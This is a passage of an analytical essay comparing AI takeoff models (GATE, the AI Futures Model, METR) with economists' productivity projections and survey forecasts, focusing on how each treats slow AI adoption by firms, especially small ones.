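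In a review that Epoch AI requested and published, an economist praises GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously, "very much unlike many discussions by technology leaders." The economist mainly criticizes the model for using a single fixed number to describe how well AI and people work together, since that relationship may change as AI improves. An AI system might begin by doing routine work for an experienced employee and end up supervising or replacing that employee. The economist also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, since AI companies don't bear all the risks they create.

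Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Epoch AI also published, thinks GATE's projections are much too slow. He argues that its assumptions in effect ignore AI that works faster or better than people, and calls this a fatal flaw. When he ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, it was less aggressive than his median expectation. Greenblatt expects AI to change nearly everything and the other reviewer is an economist, but neither mentions adoption lags.

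### Models of a takeoff inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a detailed scenario of rapid progress called AI 2027, avoids the problem of slow customers by modeling almost nothing outside AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows how far AI can automate and speed up its own software research. It passes through several milestones:

| Milestone | What it means |
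|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI can replace an AI project's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can replace all of its human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two milestones require only the organization that built the AI to adopt it. The last two concern abilities in general, which the model estimates only very roughly from progress in AI research. None of the milestones requires a change in economic output. Converting paths like these into GDP takes a separate economic model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, and its extreme scenario reaches 15% growth by 2030.

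GATE includes the wider economy but not adoption lags, which makes its forecasts more aggressive. The AI Futures Model's forecasts are more cautious because it leaves out automation in the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, thinks AI would speed up its own progress further if it automated chip production and the economy in general. Partly for this reason, he puts the probability that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. If slow organizations never adopted AI, part of that boost would disappear, but the model's dates wouldn't change because they don't include it.

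A simpler model from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has the same focus. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In February, METR forecast that the automated share of AI research would pass 99% in late 2032 if computing power and algorithms kept improving at their current rates.

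### What changed in 2026

Forecasters moved their dates earlier several times during the year. The older models now give earlier dates too, because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

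In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. To estimate that date, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

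A simplified version of the method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that a company would no longer need human programmers once the speed-up reached a factor of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

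Coding uplift in effect measures how deeply AI companies use their own product. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though employees may well overestimate it. No comparable figure exists for ordinary firms, but most large American firms still reported no use of AI in the autumn of 2026.

Another method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates a leading AI company's revenue, which does depend on ordinary customers. The forecasters assume that revenue rises with capability and guess how much a company would be earning when it had an Automated Coder. If customers were slow to buy, revenue would rise less for each improvement in AI, and the method would give a later date even if capability were on schedule. Patel's inference from low revenue to weak models has the same weakness.

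The August update also added a lag inside the AI company. Developers have to retrain their models before they can benefit from a new algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The forecasters made clear that their dates assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar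 work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

Their forecast is about what AI can automate, so it could come true in December 2027 while most accountants are still doing their jobs. Actual automation might then follow within a year or take more than a decade.

Lags inside AI companies have a much greater effect on these models' forecasts. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock consider these delays small, because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, but each day of waiting still delays superintelligence by more than two days.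 An eight-year wait in half of the world's offices would not change the forecast, because the takeoff model doesn't include offices.

### Whether AI needs the rest of the economy to learn

That result depends on AI being able to learn most white-collar work without being widely used. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project treats the step from superhuman researcher to general expert as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect slower progress usually think something outside AI research will delay that step, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's findings about Anthropic can't settle this, because they concern only the automation of AI research.

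Slow adoption could delay AI capability as well as growth if the data AI needs to improve can come only from real use. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Tom Reed's argument that the data needed for superintelligence in most fields outside coding "will only become available through deployment." The post presents a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slow to learn which research results have real value. In this variant, AI better than top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029, or in June 2027 with the AI Futures Project's faster rate of learning.

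The 20-month difference comes from an assumption that AI learns this kind of judgment at a sixth of the speed, not from data on adoption, but it suggests how large the effect could be. The effect would depend heavily on which organizations have to supply the data AI learns from. A few hundred eager hospitals and law firms could probably teach AI most of medicine and law, and their slower competitors would add little. Work that happens mostly in slow organizations, such as running a care home or pricing roof repairs, would be harder for AI to learn without their data.

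## How economic projections and expert forecasts treat adoption

Economists who project AI's effect on growth usually assume that firms will adopt it about as fast as they adopted electricity, computers or mobile phones. They estimate that AI will add between less than 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The best-known projections don't treat small organizations separately. In a survey published in March 2026, economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason.

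### The exposure recipe

Most of these projections multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share adopted × cost saving

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up substantially. If exposed tasks make up 30% of the economy, organizations use AI for a third of them, and AI cuts the cost of that third by 20%, productivity rises by 2%.

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known of these projections in 2024. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI made up about 20% of the economy and that AI would be profitable to use for 23% of them, so the affected tasks would account for 4.6% of GDP. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and equipment used to produce it) by less than 0.66% over ten years.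 This implies an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. AI tools have reduced labor by a larger percentage in experiments, but labor is only part of a task's cost.

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thought AI could do little work profitably, not because he thought organizations would adopt it slowly. His formula has no term for the speed of adoption, so he in effect assumes that organizations adopt every profitable use of AI within the ten years. If they adopted only half of those uses by then, the gain would be 0.33%.

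The 23% figure does reflect a barrier that matters to small firms. It comes from the computer vision study by Svanberg and others, in which each firm had to build its own system. Now that firms can rent a general model, the share worth automating could be much higher. If it were 100%, Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate would rise to 2.9%.

Projections that multiply the exposed share of the economy by the adoption rate and the saving can't produce an economic takeoff, however fast adoption is. If 40% of the economy is exposed, adoption is complete and the saving is 25%, productivity rises by 10% once and then stops rising. These projections leave out new products and any effect of AI on research, which are the main reasons some people expect growth to accelerate.

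### Adoption curves borrowed from older technologies

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added an adoption curve to Acemoglu's formula in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025). The curve combines the histories of the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, starting each from its first mass-market product. Between 40% and 50% of workers were using each technology by the end of its first decade. Adoption then slowed sharply but continued.

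Arnon estimated that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same ratings of tasks. The main difference is that Acemoglu left out tasks in which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, while Arnon counted them as 70% exposed. Arnon kept the assumption that AI would be profitable to use for 23% of exposed tasks, and expected labor savings to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

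Arnon projects that AI will make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades as adoption nears its limit. A wider definition of exposure raises the 2075 gain to 4.4%, but Arnon gives no projection for faster or slower adoption. By his formula, the 2035 gain would be 0.75% if adoption were only half as far along by then. The 2075 gain would hardly change, because in his model, slow adopters still catch up eventually.

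In the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. They concluded that the size of the gain depended mainly on how fast firms adopted AI and how many sectors it could help. They also allowed for Baumol's cost disease, which lowers the overall gain if AI improves only a few knowledge-intensive services.

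Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) set out three paths for AI adoption in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. The slow path follows how electricity spread, the medium one follows computers and the internet, and the fast one follows mobile phones. On these paths, the share of firms using AI by 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60% in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and from 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

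| Projection | Adoption assumed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | Every use that pays, within ten years | Under 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Arnon, US | Path of earlier technologies, which 40–50% of workers used after ten years | 1.5% in total by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, slow | About 30% of firms by 2034 | 0.4 points a year, or about 4% over ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, fast | About 60% of firms by 2034 | 1.3 points a year, or about 14% over ten years |

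The last two rows measure output per worker, which rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also buy more equipment.

Adoption explains only part of the difference between those two rows. It doubles, but the gain more than triples because the fast scenario also assumes more capable AI. The medium and fast scenarios assume equally capable AI, so comparing them isolates the effect of adoption better. Across the G7 countries, the gain ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year in the medium scenario and from 0.8 to 1.3 in the fast one. An extra 0.3 points a year adds about 3% to output after a decade, which is a lot of money but much too small a change to decide whether there is a takeoff.

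*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extended the projections to the rest of the OECD and the G20, keeping the adoption speed of computers and the internet as its central assumption. It found gains in income per person of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. The model includes trade, so a country that is slow to adopt AI can still benefit from cheaper imports. But it also loses exports to countries that adopt faster, so the benefit is moderate unless its own firms use AI too. A pharmacy that is slow to adopt AI similarly gains indirectly when it sells a better drug, with less risk of losing customers to foreign competitors.

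### Where firm size drops out

None of these formulas has a term for the size or capacity of an organization. The G7 study mentions firm size as a problem in comparing national surveys, since some countries leave out the smallest firms. However, the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium‑sized enterprises* (2025) reports that 40% of large firms in member countries use AI, compared with 11.9% of small ones. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found that differences between industries don't explain why larger firms use more advanced technology.

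A projection can ignore firm size and still get the total gain right if it uses the correct average adoption rate. If AI is used for 45% of exposed work, the gain is the same whether small firms do their full share of that work or almost none. But the OECD's adoption rate is a share of firms, and most firms are tiny. Suppose a quarter of American firms with fewer than 50 employees adopt AI, along with half of the larger ones. Adopters would then make up 26% of firms but employ 43% of workers, so a projection based on the share of firms would miss about two-fifths of the gain.

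Another assumption has the opposite effect. The G7 study assumes that adopters use AI for every task where it could help, and tries to justify this by counting as adopters only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. But even those firms may use it for only a few of these tasks, since most firms that use AI still use it narrowly.

The method also makes many organizations that are slow to adopt AI look unimportant, because little of their work is exposed to it. Arnon estimates that AI could automate 75.5% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs but only 8.9% in construction. At a roofing contractor with eight roofers and two office staff, all on the same pay, about 22% of tasks would be exposed. If AI is cost-effective for 23% of those tasks and saves a quarter of the labor on them, the whole firm saves about five hours a week.

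Saving five hours a week is a modest benefit for an owner who would have to choose the system, set it up and check its work. Low exposure may therefore explain some of the delay that looks like a lack of capacity. But if AI were cost-effective for every exposed task, the firm would save 22 hours a week, more than half of one employee's time, and could lose a lot by waiting.

### The curves against adoption in 2026

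AI is far ahead of the adoption curves when measured by whether people use it at all. Generative AI reached 45% of employed American adults about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while the technologies in Arnon's comparison took about ten years to reach that range. About a quarter of American firms with employees were using AI by October 2026, close to the 30% that the OECD projects for 2034 in its slow path. The OECD also reports that use among firms with at least ten employees across its member countries rose from around 7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025.

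Arnon's adoption rate is the share of profitable uses that are in place, and the OECD's is the share of firms that use AI systematically in their core business, so neither projection measures how many firms use AI at all. The closest American figure to the OECD's is the share of firms answering yes to the Census Bureau's old, narrower question, which rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025.

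Those two figures are compatible with almost any of the OECD's paths. If adoption kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach about 35% in 2034, near the slow path. A logistic curve through the same two points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches nearly 90% that year, well above the fast path. The projections therefore depend on which older technology AI is assumed to resemble, and we can't determine that from current data.

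Surveys of extensive use give a lower starting point. In the United Kingdom, about 4% to 5% of both the smallest and the largest businesses said in June 2026 that they used AI extensively. That share would have to grow more than sixfold to reach even 30% by 2034. It could, since the share of UK businesses using any AI nearly tripled in under three years, but the rapid spread of chatbots doesn't make it certain.

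### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters," who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

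Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay its use.

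On average, economists gave a 47.4% probability to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress, or 61.4% to one or the other. The table shows the median forecasts of annual American GDP growth:

| Group and period | Overall forecast | If AI progress is slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
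| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

Economists' overall forecast is the same as Cowen's. Their median forecast for the years to 2029 rose by only 0.8 points even when they assumed rapid AI progress, so doubt that AI will improve doesn't explain why the forecast is low.

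They most often explained this by saying that AI would spread late and unevenly, and many cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about scientific breakthroughs. That is closer to the argument that growth can bypass slow organizations than to a belief that those organizations will adopt AI quickly.

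The survey also asked directly about depth of use, measured as the share of American work hours that generative AI assists. That share was an estimated 3.35% in 2024. Economists expected it to reach 10.1% in 2030 overall, and 24.2% if AI progress was rapid. For 2050, they expected 40% and 62%. So even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, they expected it to play no part in about three-quarters of the hours worked that year.

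The economists' growth forecasts fit the exposure recipe surprisingly well. Raising AI's share of work hours from 3.35% to 24.2%, with a 30% gain in each of those hours, adds about 6% to output per hour, or about one point a year from 2024 to 2030. The economists forecast productivity growth 1.2 points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow. The weakest part of this calculation is the 30% gain, which is the OECD's estimate from experiments with early AI tools. A system better than most people at most tasks should raise productivity by much more than that. The economists may have assumed that bottlenecks would prevent any larger gain, or they may not have fully worked out what the scenario implies.

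The forecasts to 2029 are also a poor measure of what forecasters believe about adoption. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so in the rapid scenario the best systems might arrive after 2029, too late to affect growth in the forecast period even if adoption were instant.

The later forecasts avoid this problem, but they wouldn't show a boom in the 2030s that had ended by 2045, because nobody was asked about growth between 2030 and 2045. The income forecasts suggest that economists didn't expect such a boom. They put median household income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, at $100,000 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress. A large boom should have left a wider gap, unless nearly all of the gains went to richer households.

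There is considerable uncertainty around the median forecasts. For 2045–2049 with rapid progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% growth, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. The top of the typical AI expert's range was 9.3%, still below Amodei's 10% to 20%.

The sample could have affected the results. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 121 were in the final sample. The economists in the sample were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the survey's charts of past growth moved forecasts closer to the historical trend.

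### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham drew a different conclusion from published forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and people who expect explosive growth could accept much of each other's reasoning about adoption and bottlenecks, but they have very different AI systems in mind.

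Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level was. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. They acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario may have pictured different systems, in which case a disagreement about AI would be counted as one about economics.

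The 0.3% also needs careful interpretation because the typical economist thought rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is therefore has little effect on growth forecasts. A quarter of economists put the probability at 6.7% or less and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points.

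To explain their method, the researchers imagine two forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% probability and expects it to bring growth of 8%, while the other gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6%. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the spread, and disagreement about its effects accounts for 3.1%.

Both findings can therefore be right about the people they cover. Most economists in the survey expect a modest economic response to AI, however capable it is, and they disagree about how modest. Cunningham's comparison also included people who expect AI to transform the economy, and their forecasts depend heavily on when it arrives. In February 2026, a second panel run by the institute gave higher probabilities to rapid AI progress, yet its economic forecasts were little different. Better AI alone is apparently not enough to change this group's views on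 growth.

### Scoring the forecasts, and what revenue can show

Most forecasts about AI itself have been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

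This is a good reason to put the probability of rapid progress above economists' 14%. It is a much weaker reason to raise a growth forecast, because mathematics scores don't depend on whether organizations have changed how they work. Even if economists had been certain of rapid progress, they would have forecast only 3.3% growth for the years to 2029. Showing that they are wrong about adoption would require scoring their forecasts of AI-assisted work hours or productivity, most of which are for 2030 or later.

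Revenue is a closer measure of adoption because customers have to decide to pay. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion a year in July. Sales on that scale make it unlikely that organizations in general are ignoring AI.

Revenue is a poor measure of adoption by small organizations, though. If all 62.3 million workers at American firms with fewer than 500 employees had a $20-a-month subscription, the total would be $15 billion a year, or 15% of the July figure. If only a quarter did, it would be under $4 billion. AI companies could therefore beat every revenue forecast by selling to programmers, large companies and consumers while most small firms bought nothing.

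Revenue figures can also miss small firms that do use AI. A plumbing wholesaler might use it through its accounting software, but the software company pays the AI developer, so the wholesaler doesn't appear as a customer. A clerk using a free chatbot brings in no subscription revenue. Forecasters could learn about small firms from sales only if AI companies published revenue by customer size, including the customers of the software companies they supply. Even then, the figures would show only spending, and a firm can pay for a subscription for years without changing how it handles an order.
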